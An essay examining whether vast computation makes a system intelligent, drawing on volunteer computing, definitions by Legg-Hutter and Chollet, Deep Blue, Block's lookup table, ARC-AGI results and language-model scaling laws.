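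Some of the entries are debatable. Researchers used Folding@home together with a program called FAST, which runs a batch of simulations and maps the shapes the protein has taken. It then ranks those shapes by how likely a new simulation from each is to produce useful data, and starts the next batch from the best ones. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, this often finds a change of shape with orders of magnitude less simulation than other methods. This involves a little learning and some choice about what to simulate next, though researchers wrote the ranking rule and chose the feature to look for.

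Past results improved SETI@home's performance a little by reducing the work spent on catching errors, but they didn't make the program any better at recognising a signal. At first, two computers did every job and the system accepted their results only if they agreed, which wasted half the computing power. Later, the software gradually exempted computers with a good record from most of this checking, and the waste fell to a few percent.

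Bitcoin is marked "partly" for obtaining its own resources because its payment rule attracts investment automatically, without a recruiter. People still decide whether to buy the machines, and nothing in the software plans to acquire them. Folding@home and SETI@home got their machines because people recruited volunteers, and SETI@home's organisers created leader boards that led some participants to buy more powerful computers. A computer worm, which copies itself onto other people's machines, is a clearer "yes", though it is usually a very simple program. Obtaining resources may therefore matter for danger, but it is weak evidence of intelligence.

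The "decentralised" column is also relevant to an older argument that the internet could become intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web* argued that the internet resembles a brain more closely than a traditional supercomputer does, partly because neither has a central "master" and both keep working when some of their parts fail. Bitcoin shares both features and doesn't think, so although they may help a system survive, they aren't enough to make it think.

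The third premise of the resources argument is that *anything* with far more resources than a person, and superhuman performance, is superintelligent or different in kind. The Mersenne search alone is enough to refute that, at least if "outperforms" only means beating everyone at some task. Seven hand-picked programs can't show how often large systems are intelligent, so a weaker claim, that vast resources make intelligence more likely, could still be true.

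Volunteer networks are a poor test in one respect, because their machines barely interact. A Folding@home device contacts the servers only at the beginning and end of each job, which can take days, whereas the parts of a brain exchange signals constantly. Conventional supercomputers have fast internal connections, and they give the same result. In a tweet, Folding@home contrasted its scattered calculations with those on Summit, which used thousands of GPUs at once. *Structural biology in the age of X-ray free-electron lasers and exascale computing* puts a newer machine, Frontier, at about 1.19 exaFLOPS, all from processors in 74 cabinets. That is more than the cautious estimate for Folding@home at its peak, but running a protein simulation on Frontier doesn't make it a different kind of program.

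### Is web search still ordinary software?

Search engines are an awkward example for the ordinary-software objection because current ones use trained models. Google often places an answer written by a language model above the links. Chilson and Schwitzgebel include search engines such as Google in their examples of "narrow AI", meaning systems that perform a fixed set of tasks in a narrow domain. If a search engine is a form of AI, it cannot show that ordinary software satisfies the same premises.

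The simplest fix is to replace Google with the Mersenne search or Bitcoin. Both follow procedures that people wrote down in full, and neither needs trained models. The objection needs only one such example, so it doesn't depend on how anyone classifies Google.

Mixed systems show which change matters. Engineers can change the entry for learning from "no" to "yes" by adding a trained ranking model to an index lookup, while keeping the same machines, building and owner. Adding another 15,000 PCs to the old index would not have changed that entry.

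The objection has a weakness, however, because a search service gradually becomes less like ordinary software as engineers add trained parts, with no obvious point at which it stops being ordinary software. A service that can also hold a conversation, write a program and plan a holiday can do a much wider range of tasks than the index alone, so the objection may not apply to it.

### Do we call things AI only until we are used to them?

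John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reputedly complained that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar complaint in a 1991 interview quoted in TechRadar's *What will people do in the year 2050*. He compared AI to a magic trick, which stops being magic once you know how it is done. His example was machine vision, which people did not consider AI even though it was by then a $300 million business.

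If they are right, perhaps we call the Mersenne search unintelligent only because we are used to computers doing arithmetic. The objection would rest on a prejudice that could also lead us to dismiss a truly intelligent system after a few years of using it.

This is a real risk, but familiarity does not explain the pattern in the table. People are the most familiar intelligent things, and nobody thinks less of their intelligence for that. Bitcoin was new and strange to almost everyone when it appeared in 2009, but it could not learn or do a second task, and hardly anyone took it for a mind.

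Writing criteria down in advance also gives some protection against choosing them to exclude a particular system. The 2001 essay on the Web listed abilities expected of an intelligent system, including learning, common sense, planning and responding to a changeable environment, all at the level of an average person. Bitcoin fails these criteria, which could not have been chosen to exclude it because they predate it by eight years. A list like this can also count in favour of AI, since a new system might satisfy it.

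Kurzweil's comparison with magic does show that knowing how a system works is a bad reason to deny that it's intelligent. Explaining a trick shows that it wasn't magic, but people would be no less intelligent if neuroscientists explained the brain completely. The fact that a program only follows a procedure is therefore a poor reason to dismiss it. A much better reason is that it can do only one thing and never gets better at it.

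Some changes in what people call intelligent are fair. Chess once seemed to be a pinnacle of human intellect, so people thought a program that played it well would probably be intelligent in other ways. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, was very good at chess and useless at everything else, which gave people good reason to revise their view of chess as a test of intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any list of tasks is likely to favour the species that wrote it. People, for example, cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they function in only a narrow range of environments. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no neutral way to combine all of a system's possible goals and environments into one score of intelligence. They also think that every intelligence is narrow in some ways, with no sharp break between narrow and general.

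On this view, a search engine may have a little intelligence, so it goes too far to call it simply unintelligent. This is compatible with the ordinary-software objection, which requires only that the search engine is not superintelligent or different in kind. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also warn against inferring broad abilities from excellent performance on one type of task. According to the objection, the resources argument contains the same mistake.

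If systems range from narrow to broad without a break, even a very broad AI system just has more of something that ordinary software already has. It is then harder to say that breadth makes AI different in kind. Learning is a better candidate, since the Mersenne search and the index lookup do not learn.

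## Is performance bought with computation intelligence?

The Mersenne prime search can use any amount of computation and still do only one thing. A system that uses vast computation to do thousands of different things well is a harder case, because it could count as intelligent under one well-known definition from AI research but not under another.

### Counting only results

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives a formula for intelligence, understood as broad success at achieving goals. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a reward. In one example, a player guesses whether zero, one or two of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward for a correct guess is keeping the coins. Guessing one every time is the best strategy if the coins are fair, but if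 they are biased, a clever player will notice after some rounds and may change the guess.

An agent's universal intelligence is the weighted sum of its results in all such environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ sums the terms over every environment that a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, so none can dominate the sum just because its rewards are larger.

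The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the weight. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a trillion random digits need an extremely long program. Every extra bit halves the weight. If one environment takes 10 bits to describe and another takes 20, the simpler one counts 1,024 times as much. (Real descriptions would be longer, but the ratio depends only on the difference.)

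The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although Legg and Hutter give a more complicated rule that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Their weights favour agents that try simple explanations first. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights.

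Nobody can use the formula directly as a test, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning roughly that a program could keep improving its estimate but never reach a final answer.

Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for computation, so two agents that always act the same way get the same score, even if one runs on a phone and the other needs a data centre. They judged that adding limited resources to the definition would be "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to treat the resulting machines' power as a reason to deny that they were intelligent. Legg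 and Hutter also imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a person. We wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They value efficiency as a goal for engineers, but don't consider it part of what intelligence means.

The highest possible score on this measure of intelligence belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and every possible future before it acts. AIXI needs more computation than any real computer could provide.

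However, computation alone does not raise an agent's score. An agent that acts at random gets the same low score on a million processors as on one. The score depends on breadth, and a very simple learner can have more of it than a machine that uses far more computation. Legg and Hutter describe an agent that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after each observation. It takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. They rank it above Deep Blue, which can play only chess, because the simple agent can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

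### Counting what the system needed to learn

On the rival view, an AI system's high score on a task may show only how much its developers put in. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" as much skill as they like.

He gives the example of a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. But storing more would not improve its ability to cope with something unfamiliar, because that depends on how it measures similarity.

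Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some technical detail, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

"Priors" are the relevant information the system has before learning the task, and "experience" is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet measures both against the length of the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is how far the final test goes beyond what the system could have prepared for. He multiplies each task's contribution by the value we place on it and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

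Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 1 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. One has priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.1, so it scores 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. The other has the same priors but needs experience of 0.9, so it scores 0.5/1.0, or 0.5. They perform equally well, but on this task the first is five times as intelligent. If the test contains nothing new, the generalisation difficulty is zero and so is the score, however well the system performs.

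The same reasoning applies when an engineer solves a puzzle and writes the solution into a program. The engineer could have solved many other puzzles, but the program can't. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper someone uses to write down a proof.

This definition doesn't fully support the idea that bought performance doesn't count, because its formula penalises the use of information but not of computation. Chollet mentions computation, time and energy as factors that could be added for particular purposes, but leaves them out. A system that needed a year on a thousand processors to master a task from three examples would therefore score as highly as one that learned it from the same examples in a second on a laptop.

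In practice, systems often improve through computation and experience together. When a program plays millions of simulated games, it uses computation to generate training data, and the information it gains counts as experience. But if a system uses computation to think longer about the same few examples, neither definition gives a reason to dismiss the result.

The definitions differ most on a system that does well at a wide range of tasks because it has absorbed an enormous amount of data. Such a system can score highly on Legg and Hutter's measure and poorly on Chollet's. It would be hard to settle this by asking what "intelligence" really means, and Chollet doesn't claim that his is the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. Someone who hires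 an engineer to design a bridge, for example, cares whether the bridge will stand up, not how many bridges the engineer had to study first.

### Was Deep Blue intelligent?

In 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It could examine about 200 million positions per second using 480 chips that IBM had designed for chess.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so each further move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 35. Looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining about 1.8 billion positions, which would take Deep Blue nine seconds. Looking eight moves ahead would take it about three hours. Real chess programs search further than this because they skip lines of play that can't affect their choice, but each extra move still multiplies the work. Deep Blue's hardware let it search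 deeper, which made it a better player.

Deep Blue showed that a machine does not need general intelligence to play chess. It had been reasonable to expect otherwise, because people draw on many abilities when they play. Chollet quotes the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell, who in 1973 listed planning, perception and several kinds of learning among them. In Chollet's view, researchers learned little about human thought from building Deep Blue. Kasparov had to learn chess, so his skill is good evidence that he can learn difficult things in general. Deep Blue's skill came from its engineers, so it is not evidence of that ability. Legg and Hutter add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it.

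The computer scientist Drew McDermott defended Deep Blue in the *New York Times* in May 1997. He conceded that it was too narrow to have much intelligence, but he rejected the claim that it had none at all because it only searched through moves blindly. He compared this to saying that an aeroplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He argued that the individual steps of any truly intelligent computer would look just as blind.

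McDermott seems right about this. A single brain cell doesn't understand chess either, so we can't rule out intelligence by pointing to the simplicity of the parts. But his defence doesn't answer the objection that Deep Blue is narrow, and its narrowness is enough to explain why it scores so badly on both definitions. To find out whether the method itself matters, we need an example of a system that performs well across many tasks by an obviously mindless method.

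### A table that can hold a conversation

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that passes by looking up its replies. Its builders first list every possible conversation of, say, one hour in which the machine's side sounds like a sensible person. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins exactly like the one so far and types the next line from it.

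The machine could discuss poetry, tell jokes and explain its opinions, but only by matching and copying text. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, although it behaves as an intelligent person would. He therefore defends "psychologism", the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. If he is right, the table is an extreme case of the ordinary-software objection, because memory alone has produced human-level conversation.

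By Legg and Hutter's definition, a machine is intelligent if it can solve a huge range of problems in a wide variety of environments, even if it does so with an absurdly large table. *Behaviorism and psychologism* accepts that Block's machine lacks intelligence, but argues that the reason lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. On that view, Block's example doesn't show that we need to look inside a machine to judge its intelligence.

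The table would also be too big to build. Suppose the judge types 1,000 characters in total, each chosen from 30 symbols (26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks). The number of possible inputs is then 30^1000, or about 10^1477. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if each atom could store one entry, the table could only cover inputs of up to 54 characters.

The builders could perhaps leave out the gibberish, which makes up most of those inputs, but the table would still be too large to build. Legg and Hutter mention an estimate that English text carries about one bit of information per character for a human reader, equivalent to two equally likely choices for each character. That would leave about 2^1000, or 10^301, plausible inputs of 1,000 characters. A table with one entry per atom in the universe would cover inputs of about 266 characters, or around 50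 words. A thousand times as many atoms would add only ten more characters.

### What the size limit tells us about real machines

The table is nevertheless finite, as *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) notes, so logic alone doesn't rule it out. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson points out that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Someone could accept that the table would pass the Turing test and still deny that any practical program could, but they would have to claim that every program that passes is about as wasteful as the table. This is a much stronger claim, and a compact program that passed a long test would be strong evidence against it.

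In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) uses the size limit to defend the test. If we assume that the machine has to fit in the universe, a good enough conversation of sufficient length makes it extremely unlikely, though not logically impossible, that the machine is only a table of stored replies. The judge can say anything, so a machine with replies for only a tiny fraction of possible conversations would almost certainly meet one it hadn't stored. Shieber estimated that even a table the size of the known universe could cover less than a minute of conversation.

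Block can reply that his machine only needs to be logically possible, because his target is a claim about what intelligence is. This reply works against anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass the test. It doesn't help someone who suspects that an actual AI system is a giant lookup table, since actual systems have to obey physical limits.

Covenant-72B, a model that Templar trained over the internet, has 72 billion parameters. At 2 bytes each, they take up 144 gigabytes. That is far too little to store a reply to every plausible 1,000-character message, so any model of this size that responds sensibly to arbitrary messages must construct at least some of its replies.

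But being more than a lookup table is a low bar. Many possible systems fall between Block's machine and a human mind, including Chollet's video game program, which copies the action from the most similar stored situation. In 2019, Chollet thought the evidence put deep learning, the kind of training behind today's language models, in roughly this category. A program like that can be small enough to build and still fail in a really new situation. Conversation is a poor way to detect this weakness, because so much of what people say resembles what others have already written.

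### Testing with unfamiliar puzzles

Chollet designed ARC-AGI (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) to measure how well a system copes with new problems. The first version consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, so memorised facts should be of little use.

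In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on this test. With about 172 times as much computation, it scored 87.5%, cutting its errors roughly in half. OpenAI had trained the model on some of the public practice puzzles.

The price then fell sharply. Alberto's July 2026 commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both the original test and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, at a negligible cost per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4% on the two tests.

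The *Leaderboard* of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, plots scores against cost per task and describes true intelligence as solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". This standard is stricter than Chollet's formula, which leaves out computation. It is also incomplete, because cost per task covers running a model but not training it. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training, so a falling cost per task doesn't show that total computation has fallen.

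ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human baseline for the score is the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. The score for a level is the number of actions that person took divided by the number the AI took, squared and capped at 100%. If the person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%. Only actions in the game count, so a model loses no points for long computation between them. Like Chollet's formula, the score penalises a system for needing a lot of experience but not for using a lot of computation.

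Every leading model scored below 1% at first. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. On 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) still reported these results on 28 October.

The setups differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results, with the cost of the whole test run and not of each game:

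| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

A better score cost far more with o3, but moving Astra from medium to maximum effort on the Standard harness raised its score by 24 percentage points and nearly halved the cost. The higher settings let the model reason more, but it solved the games in fewer actions, so it needed fewer calls and less text overall. Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it was not winning these games by trying everything, whatever its training cost.

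### Does the better score count?

The 99.9% may be due to the harness rather than the model. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness that people had built by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game, it scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In Chollet's terms, the people who built the harness had supplied the priors for the first game.

Astra's harness is different because it supplies memory rather than knowledge of the games. The same issue came up in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and condensing its history. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the resulting score at 38.3%, compared with 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. Chollet responded that harnesses made for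 the benchmark are off limits, but general settings available to every customer are fair if companies clearly report the settings and costs.

This seems reasonable. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had to rely on a few notes would also play badly. The Standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, but the 62.7% may understate what Astra can do in ordinary use.

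Training is a more serious concern. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder suggests the company may have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a game with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. If developers train a model on thousands of similar games, the official games are less novel to it than to a first-time human player, and its efficiency partly reflects experience that the score doesn't include.

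The same doubt applies to Astra, since OpenAI released it months after the format became public. Its results are strong evidence that a trained model can learn the rules of small, unfamiliar games with very little trial and error, but weaker evidence of how efficiently it would learn something unlike anything in its training. EconoTimes also notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of economically valuable work, so its near-perfect score on puzzle games doesn't establish other kinds of ability.

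### Is there a single scale to exceed people on?

Legg and Hutter's formula reduces intelligence to one number, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider any such number arbitrary. They argue that one model of general intelligence might give a system a score of 3.56, but another equally plausible model would give a very different score.

Suppose an AI system scores 9, 9 and 2 on tests of mathematics, programming and handling objects, and a person scores 5, 5 and 6. If all three tests count equally, the system wins by 20 to 16. If handling objects counts three times as much as each of the others, the person wins by 28 to 24, even though the test scores are the same.

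Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid this by letting simplicity set the weights, so that no culture or species would be favoured. They admit that they didn't entirely succeed, because the length of the shortest program depends on which basic computer runs it, and a different choice can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent machines if the basic computer is a simple one. Chollet instead accepts that the weights are subjective. He thinks we should measure AI against tasks that matter to people, since those are the only tasks we know how to assess.

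A defender of the single scale could point out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why a single IQ score can be informative about a person. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that the correlation holds, at best, within one species. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests and still fail at things most people find easy. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this "strange intelligence" and expect it to continue because AI systems work so differently from brains.

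They argue that one silly mistake, like one brilliant result, is weak evidence about whether an AI system is intelligent. Image classifiers, programs that label pictures, sometimes make absurd mistakes when someone changes a picture in ways that people can't see. Critics have taken this as proof that the programs understand nothing. But people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as absurd to a machine, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

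If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the claim that a system "exceeds any individual" is incomplete until someone specifies the tasks and how much each one matters. If a system did better than every person at every task on a list, it would come out ahead under any weighting, and we could say so without a single scale. The weights matter when the results are mixed, as they are for a system that can master an unfamiliar puzzle game but can't pick up chess pieces.

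## When does more computation change what a system can do?

If a company runs its spreadsheet program on a thousand machines instead of one, it can process a thousand times as many spreadsheets. Each spreadsheet comes out the same as before, because the program still computes the same function from inputs to outputs. Training a language model, however, changes its parameters, which determine the function it computes. If two developers start with identical untrained models and one trains its model a thousand times longer, the two models will answer the same question differently, and perhaps only one answer will be right.

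The best reply to the ordinary-software objection is probably that extra computation during training may give an AI new abilities. The objection relies on programs like the Mersenne prime search, where extra computation only produces more results of the same kind. If extra training does produce new abilities, those programs are a poor guide to AI. The reply applies only to training, because running more copies of a finished model doesn't change what the model can do. It also applies whether or not the computation is distributed.

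Extra computation can also change what ordinary software does. It let Deep Blue, for example, search deeper and choose different moves from the same position. Training a spam filter on more emails changes its function, but it still only filters spam. A change of function is therefore not enough to make a system different in kind. It also matters whether extra computation widens the range of things the system can do.

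### Two famous arguments about scale

The slogan "more is different" comes from physics. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and work out how large, complex things behave. For example, ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule of four atoms, turns itself inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and is twice as heavy, but flips at a tenth of the rate. Sugar molecules have about 40 atoms, and the ones made by living things all spiral the same way and never flip. The same laws govern all three, but someone who had studied only ammonia would hardly expect a molecule to keep its handedness permanently.

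Anderson's essay gives a good reason not to rule out new behaviour in large systems, but no particular reason to expect it from a large computer. He did not claim that more of anything will produce something new. Chemists making sugar in the laboratory, for example, get equal numbers of left- and right-handed molecules on average, however much they make. He also suspected that there might be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and complexity in biology or culture.

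In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat attempts to build in human knowledge, by a large margin. In chess, programs based on how people understand the game lost to deep search on special hardware. Search also won in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues that computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. He adds that built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds progress back.

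Sutton singles out search and learning as the methods that improve with more computation. He doesn't claim that every program does, and somebody still has to find a way to apply these methods to each problem. His examples are all successes, so we can't use them to estimate how often people have scaled up a method without improving the results. His lesson is also about which methods work best, not whether the resulting systems are intelligent, and one of his successes, Deep Blue, could only play chess.

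### What the scaling laws predict

Researchers have measured how extra computation improves language models. They usually measure a model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. If the model gives that word a probability of 50%, the loss is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At 10%, the loss is about 2.3.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that the average loss followed a power law. For developers who divide their computation well between a bigger model and more training, the law is

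L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C is the training computation and C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times as much computation, which is about a million. The returns diminish severely, but they are very regular, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details of the model's shape, such as how many layers it has, made little difference.

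Kaplan and colleagues had no solid theoretical explanation for this trend, and they knew it had to end. Nobody can predict every next word, so the loss cannot fall to zero. Their formulas contradicted each other when extended to about 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and they expected the formulas to fail by that point.

Later versions of the law include a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form as

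L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α),

where L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. Suppose the floor is 1.5 and a model's loss is 2.0. Removing half of the avoidable loss brings the total down to 1.75, a fall of only 12.5%, so a small change in the total can hide a large improvement. The slope varies between settings, and *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a description of a limited range of experiments, not a universal theorem. A law like this is a risky basis for predicting models far larger than those already tested.

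The advice on how to spend computation has also changed. According to Kaplan's formulas, a developer with ten times as much computation should make the model about 5.4 times bigger but use only 1.9 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), based on more than 400 training runs at the AI company DeepMind, found that model size and text should grow equally, so each should be about 3.2 times bigger. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate this work, sets out the formula behind one of its methods:

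L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, E is the floor, and the other letters are constants. Balance matters because B/D^β stays large when there is too little text, and adding parameters does not reduce it.

DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as its earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on four times as much text and did better on a large range of tests.

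Developers have since found other ways to use computation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes reasoning models that learn multi-step tasks through large-scale reinforcement learning and search for solutions while answering. The original laws cover neither, because they relate only the first stage of training to success at predicting text. A developer could follow them perfectly and still misjudge how good the finished system will be.

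### Better results from the same computation

Chinchilla and Gopher used the same amount of computation but differed in ability, so the amount of computation alone doesn't determine what a model can do. Algorithms matter too. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure was probably between 5 and 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a two-year-old result with an eighth of the computation.

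Even the leading company's next model doesn't always take more computation to train than its last. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5. Epoch says this was because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model, which was a better use of computation at the time.

Scores have risen rapidly on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single number, and on its FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. But developers were improving their algorithms and data while they added computation, so the rise alone can't show how much each contributed.

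Controlled experiments are better evidence. Kaplan and colleagues varied the size of the model and the amount of training while keeping the source of the text and the basic design the same, so their results show an effect of scale. But they measured loss, and they noted that it remained to be seen whether a lower loss would mean better performance on useful tasks.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

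A model's loss can fall smoothly while its abilities appear suddenly. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to the economy, where we can't infer from steady overall growth which particular technologies are behind it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of apparent jumps in ability. It calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One test was adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero when trained with less than about 2 × 10²² operations, and above that level scores rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at about 10²³ operations.

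Another case was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given only one example, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google then trained PaLM, with the same general design but about eight times as much training computation, and it did better than guessing. More scale achieved what GPT-3's developers had thought might need a different kind of model.

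The thresholds can move, though. One team found that training models to follow instructions worsened the performance of those with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and helped only at around 100 billion. Another team soon got instruction-following to work in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues accept that better data or methods can make an ability appear at a smaller scale.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task takes L steps, the model gets each step right independently with probability p, and an answer counts only if every step is right. The chance of success is then p^L. The table shows the results for a 50-step task.

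| Accuracy per step | Average number of errors in 50 steps | Chance of getting all 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.98 | 1 | 36.4% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 0.999 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

Raising the accuracy of each step from 0.90 to 0.99 makes success on the whole task more than a hundred times as likely. Someone who looks only at the rate of success may think the model has suddenly acquired an ability, even though its errors have fallen steadily. Small tests strengthen this impression, because a model with a 0.5% chance of success on each question would score zero on a 100-question test about 60% of the time and seem to have no ability at all.

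Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on GPT-3 models by asking them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by how many parts were wrong, the sudden improvement became gradual. When they used more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from which many of the claimed jumps came, and found that over 92% of those jumps appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

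Researchers have deliberately made smooth improvement look like a sudden jump by changing how they scored it. As they enlarged networks that read handwritten digits, accuracy rose smoothly. When they gave credit only for sets of digits in which every answer was right, the same networks seemed to acquire the ability abruptly.

Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests. But those tests use all-or-nothing scoring too. If there are two options and the probability a model gives to the right one rises from 49% to 51%, its answer changes from wrong to right, although the model has barely changed.

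It is better to measure the probability of the right answer directly, as *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did on the multiple-choice test MMLU and a similar Chinese test. That probability still started to improve only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain level, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation on these tests.

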